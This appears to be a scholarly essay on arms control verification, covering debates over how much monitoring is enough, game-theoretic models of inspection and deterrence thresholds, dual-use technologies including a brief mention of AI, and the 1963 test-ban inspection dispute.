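Krass claimed that arguments about verification are very often "surrogates" for deeper disagreements about military doctrine and about whether arms control is a good idea. Suppose everyone agrees that American monitors could miss 50 Soviet missiles. Smith believed that the main purpose of strategic nuclear weapons was to deter the other side from using its own. Someone with this view will think 50 extra missiles hardly matter as long as enough American weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. An official who believes that even a small lead in nuclear weapons can help a state coerce its rivals will find them alarming. These two people will disagree about whether the treaty is verifiable, and better satellites will not settle the disagreement unless they can find those 50 missiles.

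Krass therefore wanted the public debate to move from verification to doctrine. He had some evidence that officials cited verification problems to hide other objections. The Reagan administration maintained that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but one analysis he cited concluded that many of the officials who said so opposed any such agreement.

The claim fits some critics better than others. A person can share Smith's view of nuclear weapons and still want to catch small violations, because such violations may show how the rival treats its promises. This argument was a large part of the legalistic school's case, and it doesn't depend on the military value of 50 missiles.

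### Who decides how much is enough

Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification* (1999), studied the nuclear test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and treated how much verification is enough as a political question throughout. She found that the assumptions about verification that dominate American policy shape the domestic debate in ways that hinder stable agreement. Governments settle their disputes over verification only provisionally, by slowly building coalitions among people whose interests conflict. The end of the Cold War did not resolve how much verification is appropriate.

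In her dissertation on the same subject, she had already written that such coalitions succeed only if the important players at home and abroad want the treaty and believe that workable verification will not harm their interests too much. Opponents can exploit the real difficulties of designing a system that both sides will accept. On this account, seismology alone does not explain why the superpowers failed in 1963 to agree on a number of annual inspections for a complete test ban.

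The 1999 Senate debate on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty fits this description. Senators argued about whether other countries could test in secret and whether the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing. According to Gallagher, some Republicans who voted against the treaty would have supported it if a Republican president had negotiated it, and other opponents wanted the United States to remain free to test. More seismic monitoring would therefore not have won over either group.

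Gallagher's argument is a problem for Krass as well as for his opponents. She criticizes supporters of arms control who believed that their technical analysis had already established how much verification was enough. Whether a violation is "militarily significant" is not a purely technical question, because the answer depends on what a person thinks nuclear weapons are for and how the rival would use an advantage. Krass admitted that any standard of adequacy is to some degree arbitrary and negotiable. He preferred the substantive standard partly because he thought it less vulnerable to false alarms and shifts in political attitudes. He may be right about false alarms, but the experience of SALT casts doubt on the standard's political durability.

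### Small violations and graded responses

Officials who decide which violations are significant can get it wrong, and they sometimes have reasons not to look closely. Hudson Institute's *Politics and Verification* describes how South Korea, with help from some American intelligence officials, suppressed reports from a high-ranking North Korean defector who began to talk in 1997. A government that has staked its reputation on a treaty, or on good relations with the other party, will be tempted to call a breach minor.

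Small violations can also add up. The usual American standard, which New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* calls the Baker-Nitze test, is whether violations matter militarily "either individually or cumulatively". If 300 extra missiles would matter, six hidden batches of 50 are together a significant violation, although no single batch is.

The legalistic school's worry that tolerating small breaches invites larger ones is harder to answer. Krass conceded that verification does little to deter a state that stretches a treaty's limits slightly to test the response. He hoped that both sides would show restraint, in stretching the limits and in reacting when the other side stretched them. A security-seeker might well show that restraint, but an opportunist won't.

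The best reply is that a government can object to a small breach without treating it as a large one. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) regarded compliance as a continuation of the negotiations. As Gallagher summarizes their view, the parties would keep discussing what the rules meant, whether and why someone was breaking them, how to correct the problem, and what would happen if it continued. Krass similarly wanted a standing commission of experts to deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations before anyone made a formal charge. A government might first ask about one undeclared launcher. If the answer was unconvincing, it could demand that the rival dismantle the launcher, and if a dozen more appeared, it could begin to build its own. The rival would learn early that the other side had noticed and that larger breaches would bring a stronger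 response.

Graded responses require monitoring that finds a fair share of small breaches, even if the treaty could survive missing them, because a government can't ask about a launcher it never noticed. They also require a government that will eventually move from questions to penalties, which Iklé doubted democracies would do. Krass said little about that stage, except that once one party formally charged another with a violation, the matter would pass from the commission to diplomats or possibly the military.

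## The case that the rival's intentions should not matter

The arguments for strict and for lenient verification both start from a judgment about the rival's intentions. Some scholars doubt that governments can judge these reliably. If they are right, the standard of verification should depend on what the rival could build and what it would gain by building it.

### Why intentions stay hidden

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argued in a 2014/15 article, "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers", that great powers cannot be confident that their peers have peaceful intentions. By intentions he means plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know such plans, and they can lie about them. He summarized the argument in "Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course", a May 2015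 policy brief from International Security.

Governments therefore look for indirect clues, but Rosato considers all the usual ones unreliable. Historians with access to the archives still argue over whether imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance in Europe. Even knowing that a state wants only security might not help, because it may try to get it by eliminating its rivals. Deep cuts in weapons could be a clue, but great powers rarely make them because the cuts could leave them vulnerable. Government statements are also unreliable, since an aggressor may pose as peaceful to put others off their guard, and a peaceful state may pose as aggressive to deter attack.

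Rosato argues that future intentions are harder to judge than present ones, because leaders and their circumstances change. This matters for arms control because a treaty can outlast the government that signed it. The Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987 and ceased to exist four years later. Americans who judged Mikhail Gorbachev sincere may have been right, but his sincerity was no evidence of the intentions of Vladimir Putin, whose government the United States accused of violating the treaty in 2014.

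Rosato concludes that if China's rise continues, the United States and China are destined for intense competition. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to his article in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Rosato is persuasive that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions, but governments routinely act on probabilities, and a government that thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to be a security-seeker knows something useful. His conclusion also assumes that states have no substitute for knowing each other's intentions, though monitoring might be one.

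### How monitoring could replace trust

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can prove what weapons it has much more easily than what it intends, because it can let the other side inspect them. With enough monitoring, they write, the other side will detect cheating immediately and respond, "so that there is no need for trust". It would then not matter whether either state was an opportunist.

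They set out the argument in a model with two states. A does the monitoring, and B might arm. The two bargain over something they both want, such as territory, which is worth 1 in total in each period. The moves in a period are as follows:

1. A either takes costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers a division of the disputed good. Costly action can mean war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up by A.
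2. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. An investment costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is obvious to everyone, and A must offer B better terms from then on.
4. If the investment fails, A may still discover the attempt at the start of the next period. The detection probability is τc if B is closed and A has only its own spies and satellites. It rises to τo if B is open and lets in inspectors, for example.

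Without a deal, B stays closed and invests in arms, and A either puts up with this or fights. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that B stays closed because openness would help A in a conflict. B is not trying to hide the investment, since A already expects B to arm.

Both states could do better with a deal in which B doesn't arm and A offers more generous terms in return. Proposition 2 gives the condition under which such a deal holds without inspection. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

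δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that a state gives to the next period relative to the present one.
- λ is the chance that an investment in arms succeeds within one period, and k is its cost to B.
- τc is the detection probability when B is closed.
- W is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the new arms.
- V is what B can expect if the deal collapses before it has them.
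- S is the surplus from the deal: the total value of lasting peace, 1/(1 − δ), minus what A and B could each expect if the deal collapsed.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost. The left side is the largest reward A can give B for complying, times the chance that B loses it by cheating. B loses the reward if its investment succeeds, because everyone then sees the new arms, or if the investment fails and A detects the attempt.

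For example, let δ be 0.9, so that lasting peace is worth 10 in total. Suppose that without a deal, a conflict would leave A with 6.5 and B with 3. The surplus is then 0.5. An investment costs B 0.2 and has a one in ten chance of success, which would raise B's expected payoff from 3 to 8. B's temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.2, or 0.25, and the deal holds if A's detection probability is at least about 0.51. If a conflict would leave A with only 6, the surplus doubles, A can offer a larger reward, and a detection probability of about 0.20 is enough.

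Although B is an opportunist in this example, A needs far less than near-certain detection, because B loses a valuable bargain if A catches it cheating. Iklé's cheater expected to break even at worst.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring gave A no military advantage, some level of openness short of perfect monitoring would always support a deal, however strong B's temptation. This result depends on their assumption that periods are short, so that B can make little progress before A reacts. If one investment in five succeeded in the example, B's temptation would be 0.7 and the most it could lose would be 0.45, so B would cheat even if A were certain to find out by the next period. Certain detection therefore makes trust unnecessary only if it comes before B has made much progress.

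### What inspection gives away

Inspection often gives the monitoring state a military advantage, as Open Skies flights would have given the United States. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, a deal with inspection must make detection likely enough to deter B from cheating, without revealing so much about B that A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Suppose that in the example A's spies and satellites give a detection probability of only 0.3, so B has to allow inspections. Without them, A could expect 6.5 from a conflict. If inspections raise that figure above about 6.7, no division of the disputed good will keep both sides in the deal. The amount of inspection B can safely allow therefore depends on how much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. If each additional 0.1 of detection probability gives A another 0.05 in a conflict, at B's expense,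 any detection probability from about 0.53 to 0.74 is high enough for A and safe for B. If each additional 0.1 gives A another 0.2, A needs at least 0.67 but B cannot safely allow more than 0.41, so no deal is possible.

The security requirement makes intentions matter again, because B has to consider what A would do with the secrets. Even if A has no wish to attack, it has trouble proving this, for the reasons Rosato gives. In the model, both states know exactly how much A would gain by attacking. A real government has to guess, and a frightened one will probably guess high. The states most afraid of attack may therefore refuse the monitoring that would make trust unnecessary, as Iraq did when it kept inspectors out of sites that also held information about Saddam Hussein's personal security.

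Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. They note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the spending would have stopped if inspection had been safe.

The severity of the trade-off depends heavily on what a treaty limits. To verify a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, inspectors would visit reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few and slow to produce the material. To verify a ban on turning that material into weapons, they would have to visit many military bases, because the work is quick and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to defend the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the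 bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics wanted those bases included, but Iran might have refused because inspectors there might also have gathered information for an American attack.

The trade-off is milder if A can see more from outside, or if B is an open society with fewer secrets to lose. A neutral monitor could also help by reporting only whether B had complied. But both states would have to trust the monitor, and B would have to believe that A's spies had not infiltrated it.

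### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. Nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts, so they separate two features. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on a technology's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and closer inspection exposes more secrets when integration is high. The table gives examples of each combination.

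| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Inspection is risky, but states can often do without it: warships, aircraft |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | States need close inspection but can usually tolerate it: nuclear technology | The "dead zone", where states need inspection and cannot tolerate it: cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites |

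Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. States have accepted inspections because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage in the nuclear industry, but they mentioned no wider military risk.

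Satellites moved into the dead zone during the 1970s, because both superpowers had begun to use them for many military and commercial purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Carter administration refused, but struggled to show that the shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration called such a ban unverifiable, and in 1984 it also told Congress that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information. Many of Reagan's officials may have opposed any such ban, as Krass suspected. But Carter had wanted one and ran into the same difficulty, so the technology was probably a real obstacle.

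Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies in 29 episodes. The results broadly fit, but only two episodes fall in the easiest category and only five in the dead zone. One of those five, biotechnology, produced the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with serious verification problems. States can evidently sign a treaty they cannot verify, so the dead zone does not rule out agreement.

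In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe expected artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone too, because signs of military use would be hidden in the code and armed forces and businesses would use AI for so many purposes. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies the same trade-off to the verification of AI. Vaynman and Volpe proposed a solution in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that made military systems recognizable. This could work among members that wanted to comply, but an opportunist would leave off the watermark, and monitors would again have to find a military system that looked civilian.

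They had earlier suggested limiting what states do with such technologies rather than what states possess. Other governments can often observe an attack without inspecting anyone's code, but they would learn of a violation only after the damage was done, so this approach gives up timely detection.

### The beliefs that remain

Coe and Vaynman's argument works best for weapons that a state can watch from outside, such as the large warships that the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited. It also works where inspectors would learn little beyond what they came to check. In these cases, an opportunist and a security-seeker can sign the same treaty without either needing to know the other's intentions.

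In other cases, A still has to estimate how much B wants the weapons. In the numerical example, B expected 8 from a conflict once it was armed, and A needed a detection probability of about 0.51. If B expected only 6, a probability of about 0.06 would be enough. Part of the difference depends on capability, such as what the new weapons could destroy. The rest depends on B's aims, specifically how much it values what it could take with the weapons. A could avoid estimating those aims by assuming the greediest possible rival, but it would then need more intrusive inspection, which might lead a security-seeker to refuse a treaty it would have kept.

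B has to believe that A will respond to cheating and will not punish compliance. In the model, A never receives a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest false alarm rate would not change their results qualitatively, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises. A rival that expects false accusations has less reason to comply.

If capabilities alone determined the standard of verification, the most dangerous weapons would generally be verified most strictly. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, found only a partial link between how dangerous weapons are and how strictly they are verified. Some of the mismatch may arise because states can most want to hide the same kinds of weapons they most want to verify.

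Vaynman gives beliefs a larger role in a later work, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). It counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval inside a state can make such agreements possible by creating uncertainty about what the state will do. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. On this account, what a government believed about its rival before the upheaval still affects how much monitoring it wants afterward.

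## How a belief about the rival becomes a required detection probability

Neither "adequate" nor "effective" verification was defined numerically, so it is hard to tell how much their supporters disagreed about the Soviet Union and how much about other things. A little algebra helps separate these disagreements by showing how a belief about the rival leads to a required detection probability, and at what point the belief stops making a difference. The payoffs in the examples are illustrations, not estimates for any real state.

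### The deterrence threshold

Suppose first that the rival is certainly an opportunist. It gains g from a violation that nobody detects and loses c from one that monitors catch. Keeping the treaty is worth zero to it. If p is the detection probability, the opportunist complies when

(1 − p)g − pc ≤ 0, or p ≥ g/(g + c).

The fraction g/(g + c) is the deterrence threshold, the detection probability above which an opportunist does better by complying. At exactly that probability the opportunist is indifferent, and theorists usually assume it complies. A gain (g) of 30 and a loss (c) of 10 give a threshold of 0.75, while a gain of 99 and a loss of 1 give 0.99. The threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so it stays the same if both double.

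Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control treaties, and a similar one for ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks the fine, so checks deter fare dodging once the chance of meeting an inspector reaches the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket costs 3 and the fine is 60, inspectors have to check one passenger in twenty. The Munich figures roughly satisfied this rule, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before the inspectors could check them. Arms inspectors have a similar problem, because the p in the formula is the chance of catching a state that is trying to avoid detection, which may be well below the share of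 sites they visit.

The formula also assumes that punishment always follows detection, which Iklé doubted. Suppose the injured state punishes a detected violation only with probability s, and the violator otherwise keeps its gain. The required detection probability is then the threshold divided by s. With a threshold of 0.75 and s of 0.8, the required probability is about 0.94. If the violator thinks s is below 0.75, even certain detection will not deter it.

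False alarms also raise the required detection probability, because they give a state less reason to comply. Avenhaus's version of the model adds the expected loss from false accusations to the gain in the numerator. If monitors wrongly accuse an innocent state one time in five, and the state loses 10 when accused, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

### Adding doubt about the rival

The chance that the rival is an opportunist appears nowhere in the threshold. It matters when monitoring is too weak to deter an opportunist and the government has to decide whether to sign anyway. That decision depends on the following quantities:

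- q is the chance, in the government's view, that the rival is an opportunist. Otherwise the rival is a security-seeker, which for now always keeps the treaty.
- v is what the government gains from a treaty that the rival keeps.
- L is what it loses from a violation that it doesn't detect.
- d is what it loses from a violation that it catches in time.

Having no agreement is worth zero. An opportunist that monitoring doesn't deter will sign and cheat, so the government can expect

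(1 − q)v − q[(1 − p)L + pd]

from signing. This is at least zero when

p ≥ [L − v(1 − q)/q]/(L − d).

The right side is the break-even probability. Suppose a kept treaty is worth 10, an undetected violation −100, and a violation caught in time −5. The break-even probability is about 0.11 if q is 0.1, 0.63 if q is 0.2, and 0.95 if q is 0.5. If q is above two-thirds, even certain detection isn't enough, because the expected loss from a violation caught in time is larger than the expected gain from a kept treaty.

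If monitoring deters the opportunist, however, both kinds of rival keep the treaty, and signing is worth 10 whatever q is. The government therefore requires a detection probability equal to the lower of the break-even probability and the deterrence threshold. The table shows this requirement for the two opportunists described above, whose deterrence thresholds are 0.75 and 0.99.

| Chance that the rival is an opportunist | Break-even probability | Demand if the threshold is 0.75 | Demand if the threshold is 0.99 |
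|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | None is high enough | 0.75 | 0.99 |

With the lower threshold, q stops mattering above about 0.26. An official who thinks the rival is 30 percent likely to be an opportunist and a colleague who is 95 percent sure of it should therefore ask for the same monitoring. If they still disagree, it must be about something else, such as how much the rival would gain by cheating or whether their own government would punish it. With the higher threshold, q matters up to about 0.63. Above whichever threshold applies, the required monitoring depends on how tempted the opportunist is and how much punishment would hurt it.

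Below that point, small differences in belief greatly change the required detection probability. Two officials who put the chance that the rival is an opportunist at 10 and 20 percent would both say it is probably a security-seeker, but the first needs a detection probability of 0.11 and the second needs 0.63. In this example, much of the change in the required standard occurs among people who largely trust the rival, whereas debates about verification tend to feature people who are nearly certain about it either way.

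A government that signs with a detection probability of 0.63 expects an opportunist to cheat. It accepts that risk because the rival probably isn't an opportunist, and monitoring only limits the damage if it is. At 0.75, monitoring deters an opportunist from cheating, so the value of signing jumps. If q is 0.5, signing is worth about −10 with a detection probability of 0.74 and +10 with 0.75. No government knows its rival's payoffs well enough to rely on a difference of 0.01, so a cautious one would want some margin above its estimate of the threshold.

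The required detection probability depends on more than beliefs about the rival. Krass thought that arguments about verification were often arguments about military doctrine, and in this calculation doctrine affects L. If an undetected violation would cost 30 instead of 100, a government that puts q at 0.2 needs no monitoring, and one that puts it at 0.5 needs a detection probability of 0.80, or less if the threshold is lower. Timely detection lowers d. If monitors discover violations so late that each one still costs 50, the government that puts q at 0.2 cannot break even at any detection probability and would have to rely on deterrence.

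The political scientist Andrew Kydd reversed the question in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), asking how much trust a security-seeker needs before it will cooperate. He defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In the example, a government with no monitoring must be at least 91 percent confident that its rival is a security-seeker. If monitoring doesn't deter the opportunist, a detection probability of 0.5 lowers that minimum only to 84 percent, a probability of 0.9 lowers it to 59 percent, and certain detection lowers it to 33 percent. Monitoring can therefore replace trust, but it replaces very little unless detection is likely.

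### A security-seeker that hedges

Kydd's minimum applies to both parties, since cooperation requires each to trust the other enough. So far we have assumed that the security-seeker keeps the treaty no matter what it fears. In the spiral model, it might instead build a few undeclared missiles in case the other side is doing the same.

Suppose a security-seeker thinks there is a chance r that the other side will cheat without being found out in time. A secret reserve would spare it a loss of h if that happened. If monitors discover the reserve, the security-seeker loses c. It cheats when

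(1 − p)rh > pc.

If h is 40, c is 10 and p is 0.5, a security-seeker cheats when r, its estimate of the chance that the rival will cheat, is above 0.25. A security-seeker that puts that chance at one in five will keep the treaty, while one with the same aims that puts it at one in three will cheat.

The condition has the same form as the one for an opportunist, with rh in place of g. A security-seeker that estimates a three in four chance of being cheated is as hard to deter as the opportunist that stood to gain 30, since both have a threshold of 0.75. If the security-seeker were certain that the other side was cheating, its threshold would be 0.80.

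Penalties, however, may affect the two differently. Raising c from 10 to 15 lowers the opportunist's threshold from 0.75 to about 0.67. The same threat might convince a security-seeker that the other side is looking for a pretext and intends to cheat. If it raised r from 0.25 to 0.5, the security-seeker's threshold would rise from 0.50 to about 0.57 despite the heavier penalty. This is the disagreement between the deterrence model and the spiral model in its simplest form. Settling it requires evidence about how threats affect r, which the algebra does not provide.

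The earlier calculation also fails if the security-seeker is fearful. A government that put q at 0.2 was willing to sign with a detection probability of 0.63, because it expected the security-seeker to comply. If the security-seeker puts its own risk at 0.5, its threshold is about 0.67, so at 0.63 both kinds of rival would cheat.

The government could respond by monitoring the rival more, or by letting the rival monitor it more closely. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the government will cheat and cannot detect this in time, so r is 0.5. If the rival could detect cheating in time with probability 0.3, r would fall to 0.35 and the rival's threshold to about 0.58. The rival would then keep the treaty at a detection probability of 0.63. A government that monitors its rival but refuses to be monitored may therefore increase the risk it is trying to detect. Both sides need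 assurance, although the inspections that provide it may also expose secrets, as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

### Keeping the detection probability up

These calculations treat the detection probability as a fixed property of the treaty. In practice, a government with inspectors decides when to send them, and the other side tries to guess when they will come.

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found several "paradoxes of information". One is that states use verification technology less often as it gets better. A simple inspection game, a mathematical model in which one player decides whether to violate a rule and another decides how to inspect and respond, shows how this can happen. Suppose each inspection costs money and the inspecting state hasn't promised to carry it out. If the rival always complied, the inspector would save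 money by not inspecting, and then the rival would start to cheat. The two settle on a pattern in which the inspector inspects just often enough to keep the overall detection probability at an opportunist's threshold. If that threshold is 0.75 and the equipment catches 80 percent of violations, the inspector inspects about 94 percent of the time. With perfect equipment, it inspects 75 percent of the time, and the overall detection probability is the same.

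The rival cheats just often enough to make an inspection worth its cost. If an inspection costs 2 and catching a violation saves 95, the rival cheats about 2.6 percent of the time with the weaker equipment and 2.1 percent with perfect equipment. In this game, a heavier penalty lets the inspector visit less often but does not reduce cheating. Both results depend on inspections being optional and expensive, so they fit visits by inspectors better than satellites, which cost little extra to use once they are in orbit.

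Dresher (1962), in the RAND memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied inspectors who have a limited number of visits. Under a nuclear test ban, for example, the inspector may investigate only a fixed number of suspicious seismic events. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, sets out the general form of the game. The inspected state knows how many inspections are left and can violate the treaty during any event, but an inspection of that event is certain to catch the violation.

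Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use across two events, and a state gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 from a detected one. If the inspector always inspects the same event, the state can safely violate at the other. The inspector's best plan is to inspect the first event with probability one-third. A state that violates immediately then succeeds two times in three and is caught one time in three, for an average gain of one-third. A state that waits can violate safely if the inspection has already been used, which happens one time in three, and otherwise complies, so its average gain is also one-third.

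More inspections reduce the violator's gain but do not eliminate it until there are enough for every event. With ten events, the average gain is 0.82 if the inspector has one inspection, 0.20 with five and 0.04 with seven. Any quota that the other side can count has this weakness, including the annual number of inspections that the superpowers negotiated over in 1963. It matters most for violations that are over quickly, like a nuclear test, whereas a hidden missile would still be there when next year's inspections began. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomizing device to decide when they happen, so the inspector would not run out of inspections.

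Dresher's game treated one side's loss as the other's gain, so the inspector gained from catching a violator. In his 1966 version of the game, Michael Maschler assumed that both sides are worse off after a detected violation than if the state had complied, because the inspector wants the treaty to prevent cheating. He also let the inspector announce its plan in advance and commit to it.

The benefit can be large. In the game with two events, suppose the inspector loses half as much from a detected violation as from an undetected one. Without an announcement, von Stengel's formulas imply that the state has about a 78 percent chance of violating the treaty at some point. If the inspector publicly commits to inspecting the first event with a probability just over one-third, the state does slightly better by complying while the inspection is still available. It then violates the treaty only if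 the inspection has been used up, so the chance of a violation falls to about one-third, and the inspector's expected loss falls by half. This requires no additional inspections, but the inspector must be able to prove that it is following the plan. Otherwise, it would be tempted to skip the inspection once the state had begun to comply.

Various international safeguards systems use announced procedures of this kind, according to *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992). Announcements also help with false alarms. An inspector that worries about accusing an innocent state may prefer not to look, and the other side knows this. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector can still induce compliance by committing in advance to a suitable false alarm rate. That rate must be above zero, because a test cautious enough never to accuse an innocent state would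 also never catch a guilty one.

An inspectorate can announce its plan without announcing the date of each visit. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) discusses European stores of spent nuclear fuel, which receive a thorough check at the end of the year and may receive shorter inspections at the end of each earlier quarter. If there is only one short inspection and it never misses a diversion, the best schedule puts it at the end of the first quarter with probability one-third, the second with probability one-half and the third with probability one-sixth. A state that begins to divert material at the start of the year, or after the first or second quarter, can then expect to remain undiscovered for about five and a half months, compared with up to a year if there were no short inspection.

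The schedule affects how severe the punishment must be. If each quarter without discovery is worth 1 to the violator, a penalty of more than about 1.83 deters it under this schedule. With only the check at the end of the year, the penalty would have to exceed 4. Avenhaus and Krieger also show that the inspector can use the same schedule whether or not the penalty is high enough to deter the state, so it doesn't have to decide first which kind of state it is inspecting.

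### When the inspector does not know the payoffs

The deterrence threshold is easy to calculate if g and c are known, but they are the rival's payoffs, and the rival has good reason to misstate them. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that in many applications analysts can estimate such payoffs only very roughly or not at all.

Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir studied this problem in 1991 for an inspector that announces its plan without knowing the inspected party's type. Suppose, for example, that a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is an opportunist. An opportunist is equally likely to be moderately tempted, with a threshold of 0.75, or strongly tempted, with a threshold of 0.99. With v, L and d as before, a treaty with a detection probability of 0.75 is worth only about 0.3 to the government, because there is a one in four chance that the rival would still cheat.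 At 0.99 no type cheats and the treaty is worth 10, so the extra monitoring is worth about 9.7. If there were only a 2 percent chance that the rival was strongly tempted, and every other type complied at 0.75, the extra monitoring would be worth only about 0.8.

So even a government that aims for deterrence has to consider a probability much like q, which is now the chance that the rival is tempted enough to cheat despite the monitoring. The deterrence model gives some reason to expect this probability to be high, but even an expansionist rival may have little use for the particular weapon the treaty limits, as Adelman argued about medium-range missiles.

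The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants in many countries, faced a similar difficulty. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that choosing an overall detection probability for a single state amounts to assuming something about that state's gains and losses. When several states have different incentives, one probability cannot represent them all. Some of the agency's administrators wanted to use one anyway, for what they considered good reasons. The American statistician Carl Bennett said they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem." He was right mathematically, but an agency that has to treat its members as equals may still prefer a uniform standard to publicly ranking governments by how much it trusts them.

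Officials and political scientists have often raised a different complaint, that game theorists always assume a state might cheat even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that showing a state will comply requires working out what would happen if it did not. This is a good answer, because one can calculate a deterrence threshold without accepting the deterrence model or predicting that the state will cheat.

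The models' omissions are a more serious problem. They generally treat a state as a single decision-maker with stable payoffs, although a ministry might cheat without the president's knowledge. Most also hold q and r fixed, but an alarm should change what the inspector believes, and a rival's willingness to accept inspection may reveal something about the rival. Models with announced plans require a commitment that the other side believes, and a government can more easily make a believable commitment about how many inspectors it will send than about how it will punish a nuclear power.

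An inspector can benefit from knowing more about the other side even when its own methods are no secret. McCann and Dahan, in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, model smugglers and port inspectors who are unsure of each other's resources. They find that the inspector gains nothing by concealing how good its detectors are, but that reducing its uncertainty about drug shipments could help it seize up to $20 million more in narcotics a year at California's ports. The smugglers in the model cannot choose to stop, so the result does not show how secrecy would affect a state that is deciding whether to comply. A state that underestimates the monitoring may cheat when it would otherwise have complied, so an inspector with good equipment has a reason to disclose how good it is.

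## Whether distrustful states have demanded more inspection

If distrust sets the standard of verification, the governments that trusted their rivals least should have demanded the most inspection. Some negotiations fit this prediction. In others, a government's demands depended more on what it could already see from outside its rival's territory, or on what it wanted to hide at home.

### Three inspections or seven

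In the talks on banning nuclear tests, the two sides disagreed over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three in August 1960, while the United States proposed 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three in December 1962, and by February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven.

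The Americans wanted inspectors because seismometers could detect most underground explosions but could not identify them. Seismologists could sometimes prove that an event was an earthquake, for example by showing that it began deeper than anyone could have put a bomb, but they could not prove from a distance that an event was a bomb. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), from the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reported about 170 shallow earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4, roughly the signal of a two- or three-kiloton explosion. The American system could definitely identify 20 as earthquakes and had some evidence that another 75 were, which left 75 unexplained.

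William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the Soviet Union could set off a one-kiloton explosion in granite, or one of 10 to 20 kilotons in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, without much risk of detection. He told this to CIA director John McCone, and the State Department published McCone's note of the conversation as *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Foster's staff believed the Soviet Union could probably hide a single test or a few, but not a series long enough to be useful.

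Neither three inspections nor seven would have made detection nearly certain. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara estimated that there were about 60 suspicious events a year, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). If one of the 60 was a secret test and inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would find it about 12 percent of the time and three about 5 percent. If six of the 60 were tests, seven inspections would find at least one about 54 percent of the time, three about 28 percent, and 20 about 92 percent. Inspectors could improve these odds by starting with the most suspicious events. McNamara thought six inspections, or eight to ten, gave a high enough probability to rule out a significant test, a standard close to the later idea of adequate verification.

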